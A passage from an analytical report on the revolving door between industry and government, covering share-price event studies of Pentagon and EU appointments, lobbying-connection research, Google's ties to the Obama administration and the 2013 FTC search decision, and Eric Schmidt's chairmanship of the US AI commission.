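| Market return | +0.50% | −0.30% |
| Predicted return for the share | +0.62% | −0.34% |
| Actual return | +1.50% | −0.30% |
| Abnormal return | +0.88% | +0.04% |

Monday's abnormal return is worth $88 million to shareholders, and the two-day abnormal return is 0.92 percent. Researchers often report both the one-day and two-day returns because they can't always tell whether the news came out before or after the market closed.

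The share-price change after one announcement means almost nothing, since many shares move by 2 or 3 percent on an ordinary day for no visible reason. The average over many announcements is more informative because unrelated ups and downs tend to cancel. If the unexplained daily movement is typically 2.5 percent, the average over 85 announcements has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, so an average gain of 0.8 percent would be hard to put down to chance.

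Investors can react only to what they did not already know. If newspapers had predicted the nomination for weeks, the previous Friday's price would already include most of the gain, so the study would understate it.

### Pentagon appointees and European commissioners

Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, applied this method to the US Defense Department. They traced all 383 people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama chose for Senate-confirmed posts there, and looked for ties to listed companies within two years before or after government service. About a fifth of the appointees' previous affiliations were with companies, law firms or consultancies. They excluded rarely traded shares and announcements that coincided with other company news, such as earnings or a merger. That left 85 appointments from companies into the Pentagon and 85 moves the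 other way.

| Event | Number | Average abnormal return on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment from a company to the Pentagon | 85 | 0.82% |
| – to one of the two highest pay grades | 46 | 1.18% |
| – to a lower Senate-confirmed post | 39 | 0.39% |
| – at least partly a surprise | 39 | 1.20% |
| – widely expected | 46 | 0.49% |
| – after the appointee had already left the company | 19 | 0.93% |
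| Nominee withdrew, or died before or during service | 13 | −0.52% |
| Invented dates, 30 to 150 trading days earlier | 563 | −0.02% |
| Company hired a former Pentagon appointee | 85 | 0.79% |

If these companies' shares had simply been doing well, they would also have risen on the invented dates. Investors' relief at an executive's departure can't explain the gains for the 19 people who had already left their companies. Shares fell after failed nominations, as expected, but 13 cases are too few to distinguish the fall from zero.

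The gain for companies that hired former appointees is less robust than the gain from appointments. When Luechinger and Moser removed the highest and lowest 5 percent of results, the gain from hiring shrank from 0.79 to 0.49 percent, while the gain from appointments fell only to 0.68 percent. A few large jumps evidently account for much of the gain from hiring.

Luechinger and Moser recount that earlier studies of single officials disagreed. Fisman and co-authors found no significant reaction among companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney when important news broke about him, including news about his health. Acemoglu and co-authors found large gains for financial firms close to Timothy Geithner, whose nomination as Treasury secretary became public during the crisis of November 2008. An official with broad power to rescue banks is probably worth more to connected companies than a vice president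 in ordinary times. But most of the Geithner connections did not come from a job at the firms, so that study is only loosely about the revolving door.

In *The European Commission and the revolving door* (2020), the same two economists studied companies that hired former European commissioners who had served between 1985 and 2014. One of the best-known moves was that of Martin Bangemann, the commissioner for industry and telecommunications, to the Spanish telephone company Telefónica in 1999. According to a summary from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, *Do companies benefit from recruiting former EU Commissioners?* (2020), the share price rose by 0.57 percent on the day across 51 announcements, and the two-day figure was almost the same.

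Share prices rose more if the commissioner had held an important portfolio or the presidency, or had left office less than two years earlier. They did not react when the same companies appointed directors who had not held high public office, so the gain was not a reaction to new directors in general. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from a commissioner's contacts or knowledge, because the other directors had neither. Contacts and knowledge both become less useful over time, so the larger gain for recent leavers fits either explanation. According to FAU, the only significant safeguard was a period in which former commissioners needed permission for new posts, and the Commission had nearly always given it.

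### What investors may be pricing

Some investors may expect favours like those Boeing received from Darleen Druyun, an acting assistant secretary of the Air Force. She gave the company an inflated price on a contract for tanker aircraft and passed it confidential information about a competitor in return for a job at Boeing. Luechinger and Moser cite the case to show that officials below cabinet level can greatly benefit a company. One case cannot show how much of an average gain of 0.8 percent comes from such favours.

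A company might also gain better information without anyone doing it a favour. An appointee who knows how the company works may explain the department's plans to it more clearly, and a former appointee can tell an employer which programmes are likely to survive the next budget. Luechinger and Moser also count this as a conflict of interest, because it tilts the competition for contracts. The public may still lose much less than it would from a bribe. A supplier that understands what a department needs may write a better bid, but it may also beat a rival whose product is better.

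When a company's shares rise after one of its executives is appointed to government, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the appointment revealed a policy the president had already chosen. If the president picks a shipbuilder's executive to run the navy because the president wants more ships, the company's shares would have risen just as much had the president announced plans for more ships and appointed an admiral.

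Luechinger and Moser give two reasons to doubt that the gains came from news affecting the whole industry, such as a larger defence budget or a softer attitude towards it. When they added an index for each company's industry to the prediction, the average gain fell only from 0.82 to 0.69 percent. The published version (Luechinger and Moser 2014) also reports that close competitors of the connected companies showed no gain on the same days, though such news should have lifted them too.

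These checks are good but not quite conclusive. Once the Pentagon has chosen a design for a major weapon, it often has only one supplier, so news that favours the weapon would help that company without affecting its competitors.

A newer study, *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024), accounts for investors anticipating appointments. It covers executives and directors who joined the cabinets of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and combines intraday share prices with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on who will get a post. In a hypothetical case where bettors already gave a nominee a 75 percent chance, the announcement adds only 25 percentage points of certainty. A 0.3 percent share-price gain on that news therefore implies that the whole appointment is worth about 1.2 percent.

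The study found that companies tied to nominees rose strongly in value, while companies tied to the runners-up fell modestly. The falls are useful evidence because a company whose candidate narrowly lost has mainly learned that its own candidate won't be in office, and little about the president's general attitude to business.

Recent evidence on technology is thinner, and it concerns access and expectations more than jobs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cryptocurrency Markets Reveal the Price of Political Patronage* (2025) describes a study of bitcoin's daily returns from January 2024 to November 2025. Bitcoin did not follow day-to-day political sentiment, but it jumped at certain political events, with an abnormal return of 5.63 percent when Donald Trump met leaders of the cryptocurrency industry. That return comes from a single day in a very volatile asset, so it deserves much less weight than an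 average over 85 announcements. No single company owns bitcoin, and investors were probably expecting friendlier policy for everyone who held it.

Biguri and Stahl, in *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?*, found positive abnormal stock returns for American companies whose representatives met European commissioners. Nobody changed jobs in those cases. If a meeting alone can raise a share price, part of the value of a well-placed former colleague may be in making meetings easier to get.

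The Pentagon figure of 0.82 percent does not carry over to the largest technology companies. For a company worth $3 trillion, it would be about $25 billion, more than one official's goodwill could plausibly bring in. A bigger problem is that event studies can miss valuable favours to companies this large. A favour worth $1 billion would move the company's shares by about 0.03 percent, which no event study could detect among ordinary daily swings. A finding of "no abnormal return" for an appointee from a technology giant would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the company benefited. Event studies can't cover AI developers without listed shares at all.

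### Contacts or knowledge

Lobbyists' fees are better than share prices for separating the value of contacts from the value of knowledge. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines how the revenue of former congressional staff who became lobbyists changed when the senator they had worked for left office. When the senator left, the lobbyist lost a contact but no knowledge.

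Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent when a senator they were connected to left office. The drop was immediate and lasted for years. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain by lobbyists' knowledge going out of date, which might have caused a gradual decline instead. Revenue fell further when the departing senator was more senior. The London School of Economics, in *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, gives the average loss as $177,000 and reports larger losses when the politician had sat on one of the committees that control taxes and spending.

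These figures measure only what clients will pay for connections, and a client might pay for access that changes no vote. The remaining 76 percent of revenue can't all be credited to expertise, since a lobbyist who has lost a connection to one senator still knows other people in Washington.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used federal lobbying records to look for evidence that lobbyists sell both contacts and expertise. To test for contacts, they looked at what lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. If a friendly senator moves from a health committee to one on energy, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells the friendship should start working on energy. Lobbyists did tend to follow the politicians they were connected to. They also found evidence of expertise in a group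 of specialists. Even politicians of the opposite party listen to these lobbyists, which personal or party loyalty would not explain.

Some lobbyists offer connections and others offer expertise, but the abstract of *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* reports a more consistent pay premium for connections.

Lobbying firms also benefit when their own people go into government. In *Lobbyists into Government* (2023), Egerod and McCrain found that the connections a firm gains this way are worth more in Congress than in executive agencies. Most American offices that deal with AI are in the executive branch, so the figures for former Senate staff probably overstate the value of a contact at one of them.

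### Contracts and prices

Share prices and lobbying fees reflect what people expected to gain, while contracts record what governments paid. In the published version of their Pentagon study, Luechinger and Moser found that political connections raised the volume of procurement from connected companies. This finding makes it less likely that investors were mistaken. A larger volume alone doesn't show whether the department got worse value.

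Barbosa and Straub (2020), in *The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement*, combined ten years of Brazilian health procurement data with employment records that follow individual workers between public bodies and their suppliers. When staff moved from a public body to a supplier, the public body seemed to benefit, which fits the idea that suppliers hire competent officials. When staff moved from a supplier into the administration, public finances suffered, and the pattern looked more like collusion. Public debate, however, mostly criticizes officials who leave for lucrative jobs. Luechinger and Moser also regard moves into government as the more serious concern, since an appointee can act directly, whereas a former official has to persuade someone else.

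Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, mapped moves from US federal agencies into top corporate posts across the economy, while earlier work had covered particular industries or settings. They examined the contracts that agencies gave to the companies that hired these officials, and how those contracts were later renegotiated. They summarized their findings in ProMarket under the title *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025).

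Any total for the contract money that companies gain by hiring former officials depends on an estimate of what the agencies would have paid them without those hires. A company that expects to do more business with the Department of Energy has good reason to hire someone from it. The hire would then come before the contracts without having caused them.

### The argument that hiring from industry weakens its influence

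A theory in political science holds that a company's people in government can be a loss to the company, whereas the studies above mostly treat them as an asset. The theory's motivating case is healthcare.gov, the website that opened in October 2013 for Americans to buy health insurance. About 1 percent of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama turned to Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, who had co-founded a health software company.

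*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) argues that interest groups get much of their influence from governments' lack of skill. A company offers a well-drafted rule or a working system in return for a policy closer to what it wants. If one of the company's experts joins the government, the government can do more of this work itself, so the company must offer more and ask for less.

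In one formal model, a policy has a position on a line, on which the government and the company disagree, and a quality, which both value. An industry insider first decides whether to stay at the company or join the government. The government then decides whether to pay a fixed cost to build a policy team, without which any policy it writes has zero quality. The company can propose a policy, and the government accepts it or writes its own. Quality costs the company more than it is worth to the company, so the company supplies it only to get the government to accept a position closer to the one the company prefers.

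Hübert and colleagues assume that the insider wants exactly the policy that the company wants, can't change the government's aims, and earns nothing extra by moving. They call this a hard test of whether such a person would ever go into government, because it removes the usual reasons for going. The test is purely theoretical, with no data on real appointments.

A numerical example of the mechanism uses the cost formulas from their illustrations, with the government's ideal position at 0 and the company's at 3. Each side's payoff is the quality of the policy, minus the squared distance between the policy and that side's ideal position, minus that side's costs. The insider has no costs. Before the move, quality q costs the government q² and the company 2q. After the move, it costs the government 0.2q² and the company 2.2q. A policy team costs one third.

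| | Insider stays at the company | Insider joins the government |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the policy | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| Quality of the policy | 2.25 | 3.11 |
| Government's payoff | 0 | 0.92 |
| Company's payoff | −4.50 | −6.41 |
| Insider's payoff | 0 | 0.43 |

Without the insider, the best policy the government could write on its own is worth 0.25, which is less than the cost of a team, so it doesn't build one. The company then needs to offer only enough quality to make its proposal acceptable. With the insider, the government's own best policy is worth 1.25, so it builds the team and the company has to match that value. The insider slightly dislikes the policy's new position but gains more from its higher quality, and so takes the job even though the company loses.

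The position barely moves in this case, and only because the company's costs rise after it loses its expert. If those costs had stayed the same, the position would have remained at 1.50 and only the quality would have improved. Losing one engineer would barely affect a large AI developer, so the model gives good reason to expect better government work in that case, but much less reason to expect rules further from the company's wishes.

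The company could also stop trying to influence policy if the government became capable enough. If the company's ideal position were 2, the insider's arrival would have that effect, and the government would write its own policy at 0. But the insider would foresee this and refuse the job, because the loss on position would outweigh the gain in quality. The insider would also have no reason to join if a team were so expensive that the government wouldn't build one even with the insider on staff, since an expert does little for an office without a budget or authority.

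Hübert and colleagues answer several objections. A company could pay its expert more to stay, but that raises its costs and weakens its bargaining position in much the same way as losing the expert. The insider might also leave soon after the government has paid for its team, so a government that expected this would build the team only if the insider gained enough from staying to make a promise to stay believable. That condition is harder to meet where appointments last only a year or two.

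The result depends on the assumption that the insider can't change what the government wants. When Hübert and colleagues let the insider pull the government's aims towards the company's, the conclusion reverses, and the company gains while the public almost always loses. They don't say how often that happens. Their model also assumes that government staff are faithful, so nobody in it delays a report or leaks a plan.

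Share prices provide a rough check on the theory that losing people to government mainly weakens companies. If it were true, shares should fall on the news, but the shares of companies with Pentagon appointees rose. The Brazilian results for moves from suppliers into the administration also count against the theory. Neither study is mainly about technical staff, however. Luechinger and Moser studied people in posts that need Senate confirmation, who help to decide what a department wants, and 52 of the 85 appointments involved former board members. Over two days, shares gained 1.26 percent at companies whose board members went to the Pentagon. The gain at the other companies was 0.17 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

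That difference would be expected if senior staff influence an office's aims and technical staff mostly bring skill, though the model predicts a loss rather than a gain near zero. For an office that tests AI systems, the model supports hiring a company's engineer to write the testing software much more strongly than appointing a director from the same company to decide which systems need testing.

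## Google and the Obama administration, 2009 to 2017

Share prices can show that investors expect a company to profit from its ties to government, but not whether those ties changed any particular decision. Google's relations with the Obama administration can be examined more closely because campaigners counted the people who moved between the two and journalists obtained hundreds of pages of internal memos about the Federal Trade Commission's decision not to sue Google over its search engine.

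### Four people who moved

Andrew McLaughlin was Google's director of global public policy from 2004 to 2009, then the White House's deputy chief technology officer until 2011. His White House work included online privacy, free speech and radio spectrum, according to a biography from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Two campaign groups, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Digital Democracy, objected to his appointment before the White House had announced it, as Mark reported in *Critics Rip Proposed Obama Pick from Google* (2009).

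Obama's appointees signed an ethics pledge that was stricter than the criminal law. For two years they had to stay out of any matter involving specific parties that was directly and substantially related to a recent employer. This included meetings and messages with that employer about official business, even if they had no influence, unless the subject was general and the event was open to everyone interested.

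McLaughlin's contacts came to light after McLaughlin's profile on Google Buzz, the company's short-lived social network, leaked. Consumer Watchdog then requested McLaughlin's emails under freedom-of-information law, and the White House science office, OSTP, released them on 10 May 2010. They showed McLaughlin using a personal Gmail account to discuss net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and web privacy with former Google colleagues. John Holdren, OSTP's director, reprimanded McLaughlin. A spokesman said that the messages were "incidental" and had "no influence on policy decisions", according to Consumer Watchdog, which wanted McLaughlin to resign. The office was judging its own conduct, but the emails don't contradict this, since they show contact but not a change in policy. Fortune (2010) doubted that anyone could do the job properly while avoiding every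 matter related to Google, which is a fair criticism of both the appointment and the pledge.

Michelle Lee headed Google's patent department before joining the Patent and Trademark Office in November 2012 to run its new Silicon Valley branch. Lee became deputy director in January 2014, led the agency while the top post was vacant, and won Senate confirmation as director in March 2015. Companies that face many patent suits, as Google did, gain when the office cancels weak patents, and it cancelled many under Lee. It did so mostly through a trial procedure that Congress had created in 2011, while Lee still worked for Google, so Lee could affect only how the office ran it.

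Megan Smith, a vice president at Google's research laboratory, became the US chief technology officer in September 2014. Mikey Dickerson, an engineer who had kept Google's services running, helped repair the government's health insurance website in late 2013 and became the first head of the US Digital Service in August 2014.

The Tech Transparency Project found that Smith, Dickerson and Alexander Macgillivray, a deputy chief technology officer, had each met Google representatives at the White House within months of their appointments, and called this a potential breach of the ethics rules. The charge looks weak against Macgillivray, because the ethics pledge covered only employers from the two years before an appointment, and he had left Google for Twitter in 2009, five years before joining the White House. Whether Smith and Dickerson broke the rules depends on what their meetings were about,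 which visitor logs don't record.

### Counting the moves and meetings

*Google's US Revolving Door*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, lists 258 moves by 251 people during Obama's time in office. Of these, 53 were between Google and the White House, with 22 officials leaving for Google and 31 people going the other way. Another 28 involved national security, intelligence or defence posts. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group in Washington, launched the project in April 2016 as the Google Transparency Project.

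The researchers defined both sides broadly. They counted Google's main outside firms as part of the company, along with, as The Next Web (2016) noted, firms funded entirely by Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company. They counted Congress, national political campaigns and federal advisory boards as part of government. Schmidt, whose later government roles the next section covers, sat on Obama's science council, PCAST, while still at Google. A campaign worker who later joined one of Google's outside firms therefore counts the same as a Google executive who joined the White House. About 61 people moved into government, so roughly three-quarters of the moves were out of it, although the public argument was mostly about Google's people in the White House.

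The project's other dataset covers meetings. Campaign for Accountability (2016) counted 427 meetings between White House officials and employees of Google or related companies from January 2009 to October 2015, a little more than one a week. Researchers took the names from White House visitor logs and inferred the likely topics from attendees' jobs and public records requests, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Google's White House Meetings*. Johanna Shelton, Google's leading lobbyist, visited at least 54 more times than the top representative of any energy or mining company, the Tech Transparency Project found. The count of 258 staff moves includes no similar comparison, so it can't show whether that number was unusual for a company as large as Google and hiring as fast.

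Oracle, a software company that was suing Google over the use of Java code in Android phones, acknowledged in August 2016 that it helped fund the project. The funding may explain why the researchers counted only Google's moves, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, since anyone can check the visitor logs.

### The Federal Trade Commission's search investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. Five commissioners run it, and no more than three may belong to one party. In 2011 the FTC began investigating whether Google had broken the law to protect its dominance in search, and over 19 months its staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents.

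Lawyers in the FTC's Bureau of Competition set out their findings in a memo of more than 100 pages, dated 8 August 2012. Specialised websites for shopping, travel and local reviews had complained that Google placed its own rival services above theirs. The lawyers thought this "a close call" but advised against suing over it, according to the FTC (2012). They recommended suing over three other practices: copying content from competing websites, restricting tools that would have let advertisers manage campaigns on Google and its rivals together, and signing exclusive deals to supply search and search advertising to other companies' websites. The lawyers also recommended suing to block future deals that made Google the exclusive search provider on mobile devices, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), a privacy campaign group's summary of memos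 that Politico had obtained.

Much of the argument over exclusive deals concerned scale. A search engine learns from its users' clicks, so if 80 percent of people who type a query choose the second result, the engine can move that result to the top. Microsoft said that Google's contracts denied its search engine, Bing, the searches it needed in order to improve. Google replied that extra volume soon stops mattering, and its co-founder Sergey Brin testified that doubling the number of queries might raise quality by about one percent. The FTC's lawyers noted that neither company could say how many searches were enough.

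The FTC's economists wanted to close the case. In passages that Google later published in *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, they wrote that the contracts only made Google the initial default, which consumers could change. They also wrote that Google competed with specialised search sites much as a supermarket competes with a convenience store. The programmer Dan Luu, who read the 312 pages of memos, found major errors in core parts of the economists' analysis and considered the lawyers' case at least defensible.

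On 3 January 2013 the commissioners announced their decision:

| Practice | Staff lawyers' advice | Commissioners' decision | Ground for the 2024 court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing Google's services above rivals' | Don't sue | No action | No |
| Copying other websites' content | Sue | Google promised to stop | No |
| Restricting advertisers' tools | Sue | Google promised to stop | No |
| Exclusive deals with websites | Sue | No action | No |
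| Exclusive deals on mobile devices | Sue | No action | Yes |

All five commissioners voted to close the search investigation. In a separate part of the case, they voted 4–1, with Maureen Ohlhausen against, for a binding order that stopped Google from using certain essential patents to block rival phones, according to the FTC.

The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) explains the search-ranking decision. The commissioners asked whether Google had changed its results page mainly to shut out competitors or to improve the page. Google had tested the changes on users and moved its own content down when users did worse. Click data suggested that users benefited, and other search engines had made similar changes. The commissioners accepted that shopping-comparison sites had lost a lot of traffic but did not want to second-guess a plausible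 product design.

The FTC said far less about the exclusive contracts. Its press release dealt with them in a sentence or two, without explaining why the agency left them alone, and its four-page statement didn't discuss them. According to the leaked memos, the reason was that mobile search was then a small part of the market. EPIC points out that this view soon became outdated.

The commissioners also disagreed about what they had obtained. The chairman, Jon Leibowitz, called the outcome strong and enforceable. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, Rosch (2013) called Google's promises on copying and advertising tools a "non-binding pledge" and objected that colleagues were voicing "strong concerns" about practices that none of them had found unlawful. Ohlhausen would have closed the case with no remedy.

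The commissioners followed their staff's advice on search ranking but overruled investigators on mobile search. When part of the lawyers' memo became public in 2015, three commissioners who had voted in 2013 (Ramirez, Brill and Ohlhausen) replied in a joint statement that the decision on search matched the advice of the Bureau of Competition, the Bureau of Economics and the general counsel. That is accurate for search ranking, which they called the main focus of the investigation. Politico, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *The government’s lawyers saw a Google monopoly coming*, reported in 2021 that political appointees had overruled investigators who wanted to sue over mobile search.

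### What the courts found later

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over many of the same smartphone contracts. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) summarises the findings that Google paid more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022. The contracts covered about half of all US searches and denied rivals the data they needed to improve.

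The judge rejected several points the FTC's economists had relied on. Users could switch to another search engine, but "they rarely do". Specialised sites such as Expedia complemented general search engines rather than replacing them. Google's share of US searches had risen from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, and to nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. In the remedies ruling the following year, the judge found that the contracts had protected Google from genuine competition for more than ten years.

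The FTC might still have lost in 2013. The lawyers' own memo had a section on the risks of litigation, and Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* argues that critics ignore how pessimistic the staff were about winning on search ranking. *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021) defends the decision outright. Losing might also have made a later case harder to bring. Still, the staff were right about which contracts to worry about, and the lawsuit came nearly eight years later, when Google's position was stronger.

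In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts, ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, and required it to supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement. The court entered its final judgment that December, and both sides appealed. Google maintains that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department wants the ban on payments but no longer asks for the sale of Chrome. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported. They are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the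 remedies.

### HealthCare.gov and the US Digital Service

The same recruitment brought the government skills it badly lacked. When HealthCare.gov failed in October 2013, the White House sent in a small group of outside engineers, including Dickerson, who took leave from Google. The contractors running the site had no shared, live view of what was going wrong, so the engineers installed monitoring software. The engineers also held meetings twice a day, where the person who knew most about a fault spoke, regardless of rank.

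According to government figures, HealthCare.gov was working about 43 percent of the time at the start of November 2013 and about 95 percent by the end of the month. Errors fell from around 6 percent of page requests to under 1 percent. About eight million people had chosen insurance plans through the federal and state sites when the first enrolment season closed in April 2014.

The engineers from technology companies were only partly responsible for the site's recovery. The administration also put one contractor in overall charge, brought in an experienced manager, Jeffrey Zients, and added computing capacity, while contractors' staff fixed hundreds of faults. Many of those contractors had been working on the site when it failed, so better direction probably explains much of the recovery.

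In August 2014 the White House tried to make this kind of help permanent by setting up the US Digital Service inside the Office of Management and Budget, with Dickerson in charge. The service hired engineers and designers for limited terms and sent them into agencies to fix websites and computer systems that the public relied on. It also published a playbook for buying and building software, in which it advised agencies to start with what users need and release work in small steps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed agencies in 2016 and found them generally satisfied with the service's work, though the service had not yet measured its results against all its goals. The unit kept that form until January 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and began cutting federal technology teams.

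Dickerson's move was much less troubling than McLaughlin's because Google had little to gain from a working insurance website, while McLaughlin advised on privacy and internet rules that directly affected Google's business. The Google Transparency Project's total doesn't reflect this difference because it counts each move once, regardless of the job.

### Whether the ties affected the FTC's decision

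The four moves themselves are an unlikely cause, because of when they happened and where the people went:

| Person | Position when the FTC announced its decision in January 2013 |
|---|---|
| Andrew McLaughlin | Had left the White House in 2011 |
| Michelle Lee | Had been at the Patent Office for about two months |
| Mikey Dickerson | Still at Google |
| Megan Smith | Still at Google |

None of the five commissioners who voted had worked for Google. Joshua Wright, a law professor whose earlier research had received Google funding, joined the FTC later that month, after the vote. Julie Brill was the only one of the five who later took a job at a large technology company involved in the dispute. She joined Microsoft in 2017. Microsoft was Google's main rival in search and a leading complainant, so if Brill had hoped for a job there in 2013, she would have had a reason to vote against Google.

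The closest revolving-door link was through a law firm, as in the study of patent examiners. The FTC (2013) addressed its letter closing the case to Susan Creighton, Google's lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, who had headed the FTC's Bureau of Competition in the mid-2000s. Creighton would have known how the bureau's staff thought and whom to call there. But the bureau's lawyers recommended suing Google, so the connection evidently didn't persuade them.

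Google's access to the White House may instead have affected the FTC indirectly. EPIC (2015) quoted a Wall Street Journal report, based on visitor logs, that Obama's chief of staff, Bill Daley, met the FTC chairman at the White House while Shelton and another Google representative were meeting Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to the president. But Daley left that job in January 2012, about a year before the decision and months before the FTC staff finished their memo, and the logs don't show whether anyone mentioned Google. The day after the case closed, EPIC had asked for the FTC's communications about it.

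The votes also fit poorly with the idea that pressure from a Democratic White House explains the outcome. Ohlhausen and Rosch were Republicans, and Ohlhausen wanted the most lenient outcome of any commissioner. European officials, who had no comparable exchange of staff with Google, were then also leaning towards a settlement in their parallel investigation. They later changed course, and in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over its treatment of shopping-comparison sites, the conduct on which all five American commissioners had declined to act.

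In October 2012, the Los Angeles Times' *FTC investigators said to recommend antitrust suit against Google* (2012) repeated a Reuters report that four of the five commissioners thought the FTC should bring a case. Less than three months later, none of them voted for a suit over search. In between, Google and its rivals met the commissioners individually to argue their sides. Amazon and Facebook had also privately pressed the FTC to act, according to EPIC. Google's lawyers, the economists or the prospect of losing in court may have persuaded the commissioners not to sue. The October report relied on anonymous sources and may also have been wrong about the commissioners' views.

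The record shows that Google had unusual access to the White House and that the commissioners set aside their lawyers' advice on contracts that a court later found illegal. It doesn't show that the access influenced the decision. The best evidence that it didn't is the commissioners' unanimous vote and published reasons, but these mostly concern search ranking. The commissioners published no reasons for their decision on the exclusive mobile contracts, so outsiders can't test whether the stated worry about market size decided the matter. The most useful missing evidence would be records of anything White House officials said to the commissioners in late 2012.

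## Advisers and staff paid for by outside funders: Eric Schmidt's network and the fellowship programmes

Some people work in a government office while an outside organisation pays their salary, unlike those who moved between Google and the Obama administration, who changed employers. Section 209, which bans outside pay, has an exception for staff on loan and does not cover unpaid members of advisory bodies.

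### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and certain non-profit organisations, but not from companies. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the federal personnel office's guide to the programme. No central office approves the agreements. Each agency checks whether a non-profit is eligible, and other agencies can rely on its certification permanently.

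*Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo from the head of the Office of Government Ethics, explains why the outside salary is lawful. The Act expressly allows the sending organisation to pay, so section 209 does not prohibit it. Section 208 still applies to borrowed staff, and their home institution's interests count as those of their employer.

Section 208 covers the employer but not the employer's donors. If a billionaire gives money to a non-profit and the non-profit pays a fellow at the Department of Energy, section 208 requires the fellow to avoid decisions about the non-profit, but not decisions about the billionaire's companies. Under general conduct standards, officials should also avoid the appearance of favouritism, but these standards leave much more to the judgement of ethics lawyers.

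The programme is small. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) audited four agencies and found that borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of their civilian workforce. The personnel office had no reliable count for the whole government, and it objected to the reporting burden when GAO recommended collecting one.

Congress wrote the Act for agencies, and it does not cover fellows in Congress, although press accounts often say it does. Members' offices and committees take on outside-funded fellows under House and Senate ethics rules.

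### Schmidt as chair of the AI commission

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then was executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company until early 2018. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend policy to the president and Congress, and Schmidt became its chair. Its 15 members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, all of which compete for defence contracts.

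Schmidt invested heavily in AI during those years. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, notes that the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's conflict-of-interest disclosure. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military. A campaign group's report, carried by the Sherbrooke Record, used the investment database Crunchbase to count dozens of investments in AI companies by Schmidt and one of his venture firms while the commission existed. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the Tech Transparency Project, reports that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019 that the group links to Chinese AI, while Schmidt was publicly warning about China's ambitions.

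Critics' lists are not fully reliable. Winters, for example, includes SandboxAQ, which only became a separate company in 2022, after the commission had closed. Even so, the commission recommended more public spending on AI while its chair owned shares in companies that sold it.

The conflict-of-interest rules probably allowed a general call for more AI spending, because it is unlikely to count as a "particular matter" under section 208. Recommending a contract for Rebellion Defense would have counted as one.

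Public scrutiny could have made up for some of this, but according to EPIC, which sued in 2019, the commission opened none of its plenary or working-group meetings to the public in its first year. That December, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden (2019) held that the commission was a federal agency and refused to dismiss EPIC's freedom-of-information claims. The government then argued that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee, which would have to meet in public.

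In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission could be both a federal agency and an advisory committee. The open-meetings law applied because the members weren't federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). The commission had to open its meetings, and it eventually gave EPIC thousands of pages of records. But the ruling came in June 2020, nine months before the final report, so the commission had already done much of its work in private.

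### The commission's recommendations in law

The commission claimed in September 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. According to The Blaze's *Ex-Google CEO used vast network of political connections to influence AI industry*, a hostile account in a conservative outlet, Schmidt said that year that the commission had decided to give Congress "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". Ready-made text is valuable to a legislature with few technical staff. In Hübert and colleagues' model, this kind of help is a company's main source of influence.

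Three of its recommendations have clear counterparts in law:

| What the commission wanted | What Congress did | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI research resource, giving academics computing power and data (2020) | Created a task force to plan one, in the defence act that became law in January 2021 | Stanford University, which had proposed a national research cloud, more than 20 other universities, and sponsors in both parties |
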